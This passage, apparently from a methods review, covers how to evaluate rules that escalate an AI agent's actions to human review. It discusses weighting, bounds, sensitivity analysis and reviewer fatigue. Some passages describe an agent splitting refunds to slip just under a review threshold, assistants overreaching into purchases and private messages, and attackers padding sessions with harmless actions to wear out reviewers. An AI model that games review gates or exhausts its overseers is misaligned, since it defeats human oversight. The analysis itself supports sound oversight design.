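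The effective sample size does not reveal a missing group, because cases that no logged decision represents add nothing to either sum in the formula. In the same example, the 9,500 unreviewed refunds each have a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 9,500 out of 10,000, even though the estimated harm is less than half the true figure. Hofstede also concludes that effective sample size can't detect severe violations of positivity or errors in the model of the escalation probabilities.

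*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tests how well such checks predict actual errors. Top-k allocation means treating the cases with the highest scores until the budget runs out, as the shop would if it could review only the riskiest 10% of refunds. The benchmark uses five datasets, including two real marketing experiments, and none involves AI agents. Li simulated the logging rules, so their probabilities were known, and kept every probability at 2% or more, which limited the weights to at most 50.

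Overlap depended mainly on how often the logging rule had made the target rule's decisions. When Li built the logging rule from the same scores as the target, the median effective sample size was 56% of the log, and the weighted estimate was off by more than 10% in 8% of the test settings. With a logging rule based on unrelated scores, the figures were 19% and 32%. As long as the two rules used the same scores, changing how closely the logging rule followed them had little effect. So which decisions the logging rule randomises matters more than how much it randomises them. For example, a shop that randomises reviews only for high-risk refunds learns nothing about reviewing low-risk ones.

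Effective sample size was fairly good at ranking different logs by their risk of error. Given one setting with a large error and one without, it identified the one with the large error about 85% of the time. It was much worse at comparing target rules on the same log, where its median rank correlation with the error was −0.11 across 450 logs. This makes it less useful to the shop, which has one log and several candidate thresholds. There is also no minimum effective sample size that suits every case. The benchmark's best cut-off was 36% of the log, but in a second group of tests with far more cases, no setting had an error above 10%.

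These results assume known escalation probabilities. When Li replaced them with estimates, the share of settings where weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Li notes that the simulated logging rules were hard to recover from the data, and that simpler ones would be easier to estimate. The effective sample size also became misleading when the analyst assumed the same probability for every case, because it was then highest where the errors were largest.

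The shop would have this problem if it lost the record of its rule version and assumed a 10.9% chance of review for every refund. For the rule that reviews everything, all 1,090 kept refunds would then have equal weights, so the effective sample size would appear to be 1,090, four times the true figure.

Other checks use models of the outcome. Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, fit many outcome models to the same log and separate two kinds of uncertainty. The models disagree where the log has too few relevant cases, and more data would help there. If each model predicts a wide range of outcomes for the same case, the outcome is hard to predict from the recorded information. In the shop, the models would probably disagree about the effect of reviewing refunds to new accounts. Agreement is less informative, because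 models of the same type can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, recommend a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits models of the escalation decisions and of the outcome, then uses them to simulate many new logs. The fitted models determine the policy's true value in the simulation, so the analyst can apply the estimator to each simulated log and compare the average estimate with that value. A large gap is a sign of bias from sparse data, but a small gap is weaker evidence that there is no bias, because the simulation assumes that the fitted models are right and that nothing unrecorded affects escalation.

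This check is useful because sparse data can cause bias without increasing the variance, as Petersen and colleagues point out. An analyst who looks only for wide confidence intervals can miss the problem.

### Capping weights and dropping cases

Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, argues that targeted maximum likelihood estimators are relatively robust to poor overlap. But no estimator can make up for the missing data on decisions that the logging rule never made. Petersen and colleagues describe several other responses, all of which replace the original question with a similar one that can be answered from the data.

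Capping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. With a cap of 10, each reviewed low-risk refund stands for 10 refunds instead of 50. The standard error for the rule that reviews everything falls from 0.29 to 0.13 percentage points. But the expected estimate also falls, from 0.64% to 0.53%, because the 140 reviews now represent only 1,400 of the 7,000 low-risk refunds. The analyst would credit the extra reviews with preventing 32 harmful refunds instead of 21. If the analyst also divides by the sum of the capped weights, the estimate rises to 1.2%, and the extra reviews seem to cause harm.

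Capping is therefore risky when the heavily weighted cases are the ones the organisation wants to know about. In Li's benchmark, capping made no difference when weights could not exceed 50. With weights of up to 200, capping reduced the typical error of plain weighting from 11.1% to 9.0% of the true value and left the doubly robust estimator about as accurate as before.

The analyst can also drop the poorly supported cases. For the 3,000 medium- and high-risk refunds alone, the harm rate estimated from the log is 1.7% if the shop reviews them all and 8.3% if it reviews none. The largest weight is 10. But *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that restricting an analysis to cases with good overlap changes the question being answered. Here, the estimates provide no evidence on whether to review the other 70% of refunds.

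Leaving variables out of the history can also improve overlap. This is safe for any variable that the gate did not use, such as the customer's region. But leaving out the risk class would bring back the misleading comparison in which review appears to increase harm.

An organisation that compares many thresholds can restrict the comparison to those with adequate support, or give well-supported thresholds more weight when fitting the curve. In the shop, the first option means comparing the first three rules in the table and leaving out the rule that reviews everything, though that rule might still be the best one. Extending the curve to cover it would produce an estimate, but the estimate would depend on the shape the analyst chose for the curve.

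### Multiplying the odds of escalation

Kennedy's solution is to change the rule under evaluation. An incremental intervention multiplies the odds of escalation by a factor δ instead of forcing every action into review. If the logging rule escalates an action with probability p, the new probability is

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p).

Multiplying the odds of review by five raises its probability from 2% to 9.3% for low-risk refunds, from 20% to 55.6% for medium-risk ones and from 90% to 97.8% for high-risk ones. The analyst now uses both reviewed refunds, weighted by q/p, and unreviewed ones, weighted by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The weight of a reviewed low-risk refund is 4.6 instead of 50. When δ is greater than 1, no decision has a weight above δ, however small p is.

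| Odds multiplied by | Review load | Harm | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logging rule) | 10.9% | 1.57% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 15.8% | 1.41% | 2.0 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 25.3% | 1.19% | 4.6 | 7,200 |
| 20 | 46.1% | 0.92% | 14.5 | 2,360 |
| No limit (review everything) | 100% | 0.64% | 50 | 275 |

The shop can use this to see how harm would change if it reviewed more actions, and where the data starts to become sparse. Its rule already uses random draws, so it could use any of these probabilities.

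Multiplying all the escalation odds by 20 probably isn't a rule worth adopting. It requires reviewing 46% of refunds and leaves 0.92% harm, while reviewing all medium- and high-risk refunds covers only 30% and leaves 0.85%. Kennedy acknowledges that incremental interventions usually describe the effect of more or less treatment and are less useful for recommending the best rule. The new rule is also defined using the escalation probabilities, so a good outcome model can't correct for errors in the analyst's estimates of them.

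The method is especially useful when an episode has several decisions, because positivity is then more likely to fail, as Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incremental causal effects*. When the odds of review are multiplied by five, an episode with three low-risk reviews has a weight of about 99 instead of 125,000. The results are also a single curve, however many decisions there are.

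The weights still multiply across the actions in an episode, though. In a log of 10,000 episodes with ten medium-risk actions each, multiplying the odds of review by five would leave an effective sample size of only about 30. Increasing the odds by half would leave about 7,200, but would raise the chance of review only from 20% to 27%.

Kennedy's method does not require positivity, because changing δ leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. This makes the method useless for a log from a plain threshold rule, where every escalation probability is already 0 or 1. Every value of δ gives back the logging rule, so the curve is flat.

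## Bounds, extrapolation and hidden causes of escalation

A log from a plain threshold rule has no comparable cases for estimating the effect of a new threshold, but it can still put bounds on that effect. Suppose the shop has always reviewed every refund that scores above 0.7 and wants to raise the threshold to 0.9 (the figures are invented). Of 10,000 logged refunds, 1,500 scored between 0.7 and 0.9, spread evenly over that range, and 45 of these (3%) did harm despite review. Among unreviewed refunds, the harm rate rises steadily from 3% at a score of 0.5 to 6% just below 0.7. The analyst wants to know how many of the 1,500 would have done harm without review.

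The analyst can start from the worst-case bounds and narrow them by adding one assumption at a time.

| Assumption added | Harmful refunds out of 1,500 without review |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1,500 |
| Review never raises the harm rate | 45 to 1,500 |
| Harm without review doesn't fall as the score rises | 90 to 1,500 |
| Harm rises by at most 5 percentage points per 0.1 of score | 90 to 165 |

Only the assumption that limits how fast harm rises lowers the upper end of the range. The other assumptions don't restrict how bad the missing outcomes could be, so a shop that wants to review less can't take reassurance from them. They can also be wrong. For instance, harm could fall as the score rises if the scoring model scores large refunds to reliable customers too high.

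### How fast harm can change with the score

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive bounds from a limit L on how much the average outcome can change per unit of distance between two cases. (Mathematicians call this Lipschitz smoothness.) Let m(s) be the harm rate without review at score s, and m̂(s_j) the estimated rate at a score s_j where the log has unreviewed refunds. Then

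max_j [ m̂(s_j) − L × |s − s_j| ] ≤ m(s) ≤ min_j [ m̂(s_j) + L × |s − s_j| ].

In the shop, the tightest bounds come from the refunds just below 0.7. A limit of 5 percentage points per 0.1 of score means L = 0.5, so harm lies between 1% and 11% at a score of 0.8, and between 0% and 16% at 0.9. The upper bound averages 11% over the band, which gives the 165 harmful refunds in the table. Without the assumption that harm doesn't fall as the score rises, the lower bound would average 1.8%, or 27 refunds.

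Choosing L is the hard part. Khan and colleagues advise against fixing it in advance. They suggest that an organisation first decide what a rule must achieve, then work out which values of L would guarantee it and judge whether those values are plausible. Raising the threshold to 0.9 saves the shop €3,000 in reviews, at €2 each. A harmful refund costs €40, so the shop at least breaks even if the change adds no more than 75 harmful refunds to the present 45, for a total of 120, or 8% of the band. The upper bound is at most 8% only if L is 0.2 or less.

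The logged harm rate rises by 1.5 points per 0.1 of score, so L is at least 0.15. The change is therefore guaranteed to be a net benefit only if the harm curve steepens very little above the threshold. We can't tell from the log whether it does, and whoever set the threshold at 0.7 may have had reason to think serious risk begins there.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on visits to a Yahoo news page that had shown articles at random. They kept only the visits that were consistent with a rule that showed only the more promising half of the articles to users scoring 0.5 or less on one characteristic. From these visits they estimated click rates for cut-offs between 0.25 and 0.4, where the log lacked relevant cases for 4.3% to 16.8% of visits. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. An outcome model alone overestimated the click rates. At larger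 values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the random data.

A second test showed that a plausible L may exclude little. In a yeast dataset with eight measurements per case, each scaled from 0 to 1, the fitted outcome model broke the limit in every sample of 10,000 when L was 1, and in 89% of samples when L was 2. Values of 3 and above were consistent with the data. But at L = 5, two cases that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement place no bounds on each other.

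The bounds also depend on how the analyst measures the distance between cases. This is easy with a single risk score, but comparing whole agent histories would require a measure of distance between texts. Khan and colleagues warn that when cases have very many characteristics, most cases lie far apart and the bounds become loose.

### Changing a rule only where the worst case improves

An organisation can also use such bounds to choose a new threshold. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) starts from the existing rule, whose value can be measured directly from the log. The method changes one of that rule's decisions only if the change is an improvement under every outcome curve consistent with the data and the assumptions.

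In the shop, suppose L is 0.5 and 3% of refunds throughout the band cause harm even after review. Skipping review saves €2 per refund, so it is safe if it raises the harm rate by at most 5 percentage points, since 5% of €40 is €2. At a score of 0.74, the harm rate without review is at most 8%, which is 5 points higher than with review. The method therefore raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.74 and no further. 300 more refunds then skip review, which saves €600, while the extra harm costs at most €480. The new log would contain unreviewed refunds up to 0.74, which might justify another small increase.

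Ben-Michael and colleagues use confidence limits instead of the estimated rates to allow for sampling error. If the upper limit on harm just below 0.7 were 8% instead of 6%, the shop would keep its old threshold. Using confidence limits widens the bounds. In a version of the yeast test, Khan and colleagues found that bounds built this way were 40% to 50% wider than their own. However, they leave confidence intervals for their own bounds to future work.

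Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide how to release people awaiting trial. The system flags an arrestee as at risk of committing a new violent crime if they have four or more points for factors such as a current violent charge and earlier convictions. The rule is fixed, so nobody with three points ever got the flag. But a field experiment had randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 cases. Because of this randomization, the researchers could put bounds on the effect of showing the assessment instead of on the crime rate itself.

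They set the limit for each side of the threshold at three times the largest change observed between neighbouring point totals. Among unflagged arrestees, the estimated effect barely changed from one total to the next, so the data gave some information about what would happen if fewer people got the flag. Among flagged arrestees, it jumped between totals of five and six points, which made the limit so loose that the data gave essentially no information about flagging more people.

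The safe threshold depended on how heavily the researchers weighted a new violent crime relative to a flag. If they weighted the crime between 1 and 11 times as heavily, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, which removed 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the threshold at four. The flags' effects remained ambiguous, and the method removed flags because the researchers had counted each one as a harm, so the result doesn't show that the flags were useless.

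Judges also make the final decision, whatever the flag recommends. When the researchers put the cost on the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of on the flag, they found no change to the flag's point system that was safe after allowing for sampling error. The assessment had only small effects on what judges and defendants did, so the data couldn't show that a different flag would help. An organisation could have the same difficulty if its escalation rule only advises users, who then decide whether to check an action.

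### Refunds just above and just below the threshold

The shop needs much weaker assumptions to estimate the effect of review at the threshold itself. Refunds that score 0.699 and 0.701 are nearly the same, but only the second goes to review. Regression discontinuity uses this contrast by fitting one curve to the harm rate below the threshold and another to the rate above it, then comparing their values at 0.7. These are 6% without review and 3% with it, so review lowers the harm rate there by 3 percentage points. At €40 per harmful refund, that is worth €1.20 per review, less than the €2 a review costs, so the shop should raise its threshold at least slightly.

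This method assumes only that the average outcomes with and without review would each change without a jump as the score passes 0.7, so it doesn't need a value for L. But the estimate applies only at 0.7. Review might prevent 3 points of harm there and 20 at a score of 0.9, and the comparison wouldn't show the larger effect.

It also uses very few cases. About 150 of the shop's refunds score between 0.70 and 0.72. With the same number just below the threshold, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −2 to 8 percentage points. Using scores further from the threshold reduces this noise, but makes the result depend more on the shape of the fitted curves. If the scoring model gives only whole numbers from 1 to 10, no cases fall close to the threshold.

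The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, for instance if the software also warns the customer whenever a refund scores above 0.7. It can also fail if the agent or its users can influence the score. After earlier refusals, an agent might split a large refund into smaller ones that score 0.69. The refunds just below the threshold would then include those that most need review. A pile-up of cases just below 0.7 is a sign of this.

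In an episode with many steps, the method estimates the effect of one more review while the old threshold still governs all later steps. It doesn't estimate the value of using a different threshold throughout the episode.

### Past changes of threshold

A past threshold change does provide evidence about whole episodes, including how agents respond to extra refusals. Suppose the shop raised its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 on 1 June and recorded these harm rates.

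| Score | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 2% (not reviewed) | 3% (not reviewed) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3% (reviewed) | 9% (not reviewed) |
| Above 0.9 | 10% (reviewed) | 8% (reviewed) |

Harm in the middle band rose by 6 points, but the new threshold may not explain all of it. Harm also rose among refunds below 0.7, which nobody reviewed in either month. Perhaps the model supplier released an update in June. If the update added one point of harm in every band, the middle band's harm rate would have reached 4% in June even with review, so ending review accounts for 5 of the 6 points. If the update instead multiplied harm by 1.5, the rate would have reached 4.5%, and ending review accounts for 4.5 points. The log doesn't show which correction is right, and both assume that the update affected the middle band in the same way as the low one.

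An update to the scoring model causes a different problem. A refund that scored 0.65 in May might score 0.75 in June, so the same score band would contain different kinds of refunds in each month. The analyst can fix this by rescoring both months with the same version of the model.

Changes in reviewers' workload can be part of the threshold's effect or a separate influence on harm. Above 0.9, reviewers saw every refund in both months, and harm fell from 10% to 8%. If they caught more because they had fewer refunds to check, the improvement is a benefit of the higher threshold. If the shop also hired more reviewers in June, some of the improvement would have happened without the higher threshold.

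The reason for the change also matters, because organisations often tighten a threshold after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even under the old rule. A change that reaches some regions or customers before others is more informative, since the analyst can compare groups under both thresholds at the same time.

### Escalations for unrecorded reasons

All these methods can mislead if people escalate actions for reasons the log doesn't record. In one example, experienced staff chose 140 low-risk refunds to review for such reasons, and the harm rate among those was 1.6%. Applying that rate to all 7,000 low-risk refunds gave an estimate that staff would find 112 harmful ones if they reviewed them all, but the true number was 14.

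A sensitivity analysis asks how strong the unrecorded reasons would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst estimates the odds of escalation from the recorded history, then assumes that each refund's true odds lie between 1/Λ and Λ times the estimate:

1/Λ ≤ [ e(L, U) / (1 − e(L, U)) ] ÷ [ e(L) / (1 − e(L)) ] ≤ Λ.

e is the escalation probability, L is the recorded history, and U is the unrecorded reasons. If Λ is 1, there are no hidden causes, and if Λ is 2, hidden causes can at most double or halve the odds of escalation.

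When harm is rare, the harm rate that the 6,860 unreviewed refunds would have had under review lies between 1.6%/Λ and 1.6% × Λ. The analyst uses the same method to bound the harm rate that the 140 reviewed refunds would have had without review.

| Λ | Harmful if staff review all 7,000 | Harmful if staff review none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 30 |
| 2 | 57 to 222 | 30 to 31 |
| 4 | 30 to 441 | 30 to 32 |
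| 10 | 13 to 1,100 | 29 to 35 |

The misleading conclusion that review increases harm holds until Λ reaches about 3.7. The true values, 14 with review and 35 without, fall inside the ranges only when Λ is at least 9.3, because staff were that much better than chance at picking out harmful refunds. The analyst can narrow the ranges by adding other assumptions. For example, if review never raises the harm rate, the range for reviewing everything at Λ = 10 shrinks to 13–35.

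Analysts can't determine the true value of Λ from the log. To judge what values are plausible, they commonly leave out a recorded cause, such as the age of the customer's account, and see how much the estimated odds change. If leaving out the most important recorded cause changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, a conclusion that holds for Λ up to 4 is fairly secure, unless staff know something far more important than anything in the log. When software makes the decision from recorded inputs and a random draw, Λ is 1 by design, so the analysis is necessary only where people can intervene.

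*Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) limits the ratio of the true to the estimated probability rather than the odds ratio. The method also works for treatments with many possible values, such as a drug dose or a threshold that varies between episodes, and it bounds the whole fitted curve. To find the upper bound, it reweights the outcomes by factors between 1/γ and γ that average 1, giving the largest factor to the worst outcomes. With γ = 2, an estimated harm rate of 1% becomes a range from 0.5% to 2%.

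They also describe a version in which hidden causes affect only a fraction of the cases. This suits an organization where software makes most decisions and staff occasionally step in. But when harm is rare, even a small fraction of cases could include most of the harmful ones.

### Hidden causes over several steps

Errors in the escalation probabilities multiply over an episode. If each decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of γ, the weight of an episode with T decisions can be wrong by a factor of γ^T. If γ is 1.2, the weight can be wrong by a factor of about 6.2 after ten decisions, so when the estimated harm rate is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.16% to 6.2%.

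*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that the bounds for separate steps are easy to combine if each step's hidden cause is independent of the others, but that evaluation becomes much harder if a cause persists across steps. It describes one approach, by Tan (2025), that allows hidden causes to persist but needs a sensitivity limit at every step.

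Their own method needs no sensitivity parameter. It allows a hidden cause of any strength, provided that it directly affects only one decision and what follows immediately. For a state s, a decision a and a possible next state s′, the probability of reaching s′ if everyone in state s received decision a satisfies

P(s′, a | s) ≤ q(s′) ≤ P(s′, a | s) + P(not a | s).

The lower bound includes only the cases where the log shows both the decision and the next state. The upper bound also includes every case that received the other decision. The analyst then works backwards from the end of the episode, choosing the best or worst permitted probabilities at each step. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that the resulting bounds are the narrowest possible under these assumptions.

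Their method applies to the complaint example, in which the agent summarises a dispute and then proposes a payment. Suppose staff had picked half of the summaries to review for unrecorded reasons, instead of at random, with the same counts in the log. In 10% of all episodes, staff reviewed the summary and the payment then scored high. If staff had reviewed every summary, between 10% and 60% of payments would have scored high, because nobody knows what review would have done in the other half of the episodes. If staff had reviewed no summaries, the range would be 30% to 80%. The payment reviews still depend only on the score and a random draw, so their effects are the same as before.

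| Rule | Estimated harm with no hidden cause | Bounds with a hidden cause of summary review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 32% | 18.5% to 41% |
| Every summary | 14% | 9.5% to 32% |
| High-scoring payments only | 8% | 6.5% to 9% |
| Every summary and high-scoring payments | 6% | 5.5% to 8% |

The shop can no longer be sure that reviewing summaries reduces harm, because the bounds for no review and for reviewing every summary overlap. But it still knows that reviewing only the high-scoring payments is better than reviewing only the summaries, since even its worst case of 9% is below 9.5%.

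This conclusion holds only if the hidden reason is temporary. A fault in the file system that made one summary unreliable would qualify, as long as any lasting consequences show up in the payment score. But if staff reviewed a summary because they suspected the customer was dishonest, the dishonesty could also make the later payment more harmful at the same score, and the bounds would then be invalid.

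Alvarez and Ferrando apply the method to an invented cohort of a million HIV patients who might receive treatment at each of two visits, and allow a hidden cause at the first visit. Treatment at both visits gives an average CD4 count between 140.1 and 156.4, while none of the other three fixed schedules can exceed 134.9. Treating at both visits is therefore the best schedule despite the hidden cause.

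They also choose rules by their worst case, which can reverse a ranking based on estimates. In another invented example, standard treatment has the better estimate for patients with a medium level of disease (0.68 against 0.62, where higher is better), but intensive treatment has the better worst case (0.55 against 0.48). Because 70% of these patients received intensive treatment, its worst case is closer to its estimate. A shop that chose rules this way would tend to favour whatever it already does most often.

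The bounds treat the logged frequencies as exact, so a real analysis would also have to allow for sampling error. They don't help with a decision that the logging rule never made, because the next state could be anything the analyst considers possible. Alvarez and Ferrando let analysts narrow the bounds by adding restrictions, such as an assumption about the direction of an effect or results from a small randomised study.

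## The reviewer and the recorded outcome

The refund examples assume that review works equally well whether the shop reviews 500 refunds or all 10,000. But the harm rates after review come from a log in which 1,090 refunds went to review, and the same staff would probably do worse with nine times as many. A lower threshold can therefore change the quality of each review as well as the number of reviews. The same caution applies to h, the reviewers' success rate in Chatrath and colleagues' formula.

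### How one review affects another

The notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that a refund's outcome depends only on whether that refund went to review, not on decisions about other refunds. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the assumption of no interference. It fails when reviewers have limited time, because each extra escalation takes attention from the other cases. *Operational Dosage* (2024) describes the same problem in trials of services with limited capacity, where one person's outcome depends on who else is in the queue.

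Suppose the shop handles its 10,000 refunds in 100 shifts, with one reviewer per shift. Reviewers do as well as they did in the log if they review up to about 11 refunds a shift. They catch half of the harmful refunds they see if they review 30, and a fifth if they review 100.

| Rule | Reviews per shift | Harm if review quality is constant | Harm if quality falls with load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 2.85% | 2.85% |
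| High risk only | 5 | 1.60% | 1.60% |
| Medium and high risk | 30 | 0.85% | 1.60% |
| Everything | 100 | 0.64% | 2.28% |

Adding the medium-risk refunds cuts harm by nearly half if review quality stays constant. If quality falls, adding them takes six times as many reviews and prevents no extra harm. Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing only the high-risk refunds.

Even a randomised live trial could miss this. Suppose the shop randomly assigns half of its refunds to the high-risk rule and half to the medium-and-high rule, and the same reviewers handle both groups. Each reviewer then has about 17.5 reviews a shift and, say, catches 70% of the harmful refunds. Harm is 1.8% in the first group and 1.1% in the second, so the broader rule looks much better. Yet either rule would leave 1.6% harm if applied to every refund. The extra reviews make reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful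 refunds in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal that effect. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) makes this point about internet traffic: such a trial gives an unbiased estimate of a full rollout only if outcomes don't depend on the share of other units that get the treatment. Weighting a log has the same limitation.

Load can affect reviewers in more than one way. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of the work, from desensitisation, which comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Overload may ease after a quiet day, but desensitisation could build up over months. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with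 more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it is weak evidence that having more alerts caused the additional overrides.

A lower threshold also makes harmful cases rarer among those the reviewer sees. Under the logging rule, 14% of the refunds sent to review would have done harm if no one had reviewed them. If the shop reviewed everything, the share would be under 3%. People miss rare targets far more often than common ones, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and airport screeners do. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Hiring more reviewers would lower the load on each one but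 wouldn't make harmful refunds any more common among those they see.

A reviewer's performance can also depend on the previous case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants resolved the defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a reviewer's alertness can fade within a single task.

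### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest test of people reviewing an agent's commands comes from Anthropic, which ran it on its own product through a research vendor. It published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was making Claude Code's automatic check the default. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command itself never ran.)

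The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding a human reviewer after the check would have helped very little.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. We would expect this decline if load weakens review, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report randomising when the command appeared. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of load.

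The test environment may also have made people less careful, because the testers had no code of their own at stake. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the automatic check in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands, but the 13.6% may not apply to engineers working on their own systems.

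In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but we can't tell from this how many dangerous commands they catch. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, the 30 rejections could include all 10 or none. The approval rate is informative only if dangerous prompts are common. If 60 of 1,000 were dangerous, users would have approved at least half of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

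A reviewer's decision also depends on what the prompt shows. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts typically show a command and not its effect on the user's files. A user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. If the shop redesigned its review screen, the decisions in the old log would have come from a different kind of review, even if the reviewers' load stayed the same.

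### A model of limited capacity

Turan models the effect of load directly. After ℓ escalations, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max( r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C) ),

where C is the reviewer's capacity and r_min is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to a load of 25, 80% at a load of 35, and 20% from 65 onwards.

A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through, but so does one that escalates too much, because it wears out the reviewer, who then approves them. Suppose the guard escalates one extra harmless action at the start of a long day. Every later review moves back one place, and 40 of them each become two percentage points less reliable. If half of those 40 actions are dangerous, the reviewer lets through an average of 0.4 more dangerous actions.

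Turan applied the model to the guard's scores for 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous.

| Reviewer capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, which is 19 over capacity, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss anything. One user's requests can therefore weaken the review of another's, and a log from a period without attacks wouldn't show this effect.

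These results come from a model with no human reviewers. Safety peaks below full escalation because the simulated reviewer's reliability is assumed to decline. If it declined slowly enough, escalating everything would be safest. Turan says this plainly and proposes a study to fit the reliability curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the assumed initial reliability is also too high, since its testers caught fewer dangerous commands early in a session than the simulated reviewer does when exhausted.

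### Fewer prompts and more approvals

A lower load does not guarantee better review either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

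The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Members of the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Condition | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
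|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model review first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower under standing rules than under approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than under model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because the participant approved them.

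An analyst who had data only from the first group, and assumed that people always approve 40% of the overreach they see, would have predicted that 39% of overreach actions would go ahead under the third group's rules. In fact, 60% did. The experiment can't explain the higher approval rate, because people in the third group saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". Yan also recruited 19 of that group's 35 members after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. People welcomed some overreach. For example, 88% of the first group agreed when the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight.

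### Letting review quality depend on load

The analyst can add load to the outcome model. Let m₀(L) be the harm rate without review for cases with history L, and m₁(L, k) the harm rate after review by someone with load k. Then

V(π) = E[ (1 − A) × m₀(L) + A × m₁(L, K_π) ],

where K_π is the load the reviewer would have under the target rule π. In the shop, the analyst applies the rule to the recorded scores, counts the reviews in each shift, and uses the harm rate for that load. The second column of harm rates in the shop's table comes from this calculation.

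To estimate m₁, the analyst compares reviewed refunds of the same risk class on busy and quiet shifts. Some of the variation in load comes from the logging rule's random draws, so it is unrelated to anything else about the shift. The rest may not be, because a busy shift after a holiday, for example, may also bring riskier refunds. If reviewers take the riskiest refunds first, those they see late in a shift will be safer, which could hide the effect of fatigue. The refunds in one shift share a reviewer and a load, so a bootstrap should resample whole shifts.

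The log may not include any shifts with the 30 reviews that the medium-and-high rule requires, since the shop averages 10.9 reviews a shift and would rarely see more than 20. This is a positivity problem, and a longer log under the existing rule would hardly help. The analyst can still calculate how good the reviewers would have to be. Under the medium-and-high rule, unreviewed low-risk refunds would account for 35 harmful cases, and reviewers would see another 250. The rule would therefore let through fewer harmful cases than the high-risk rule's 160 only if reviewers caught more than half of those 250. The shop could check this with seeded test cases.

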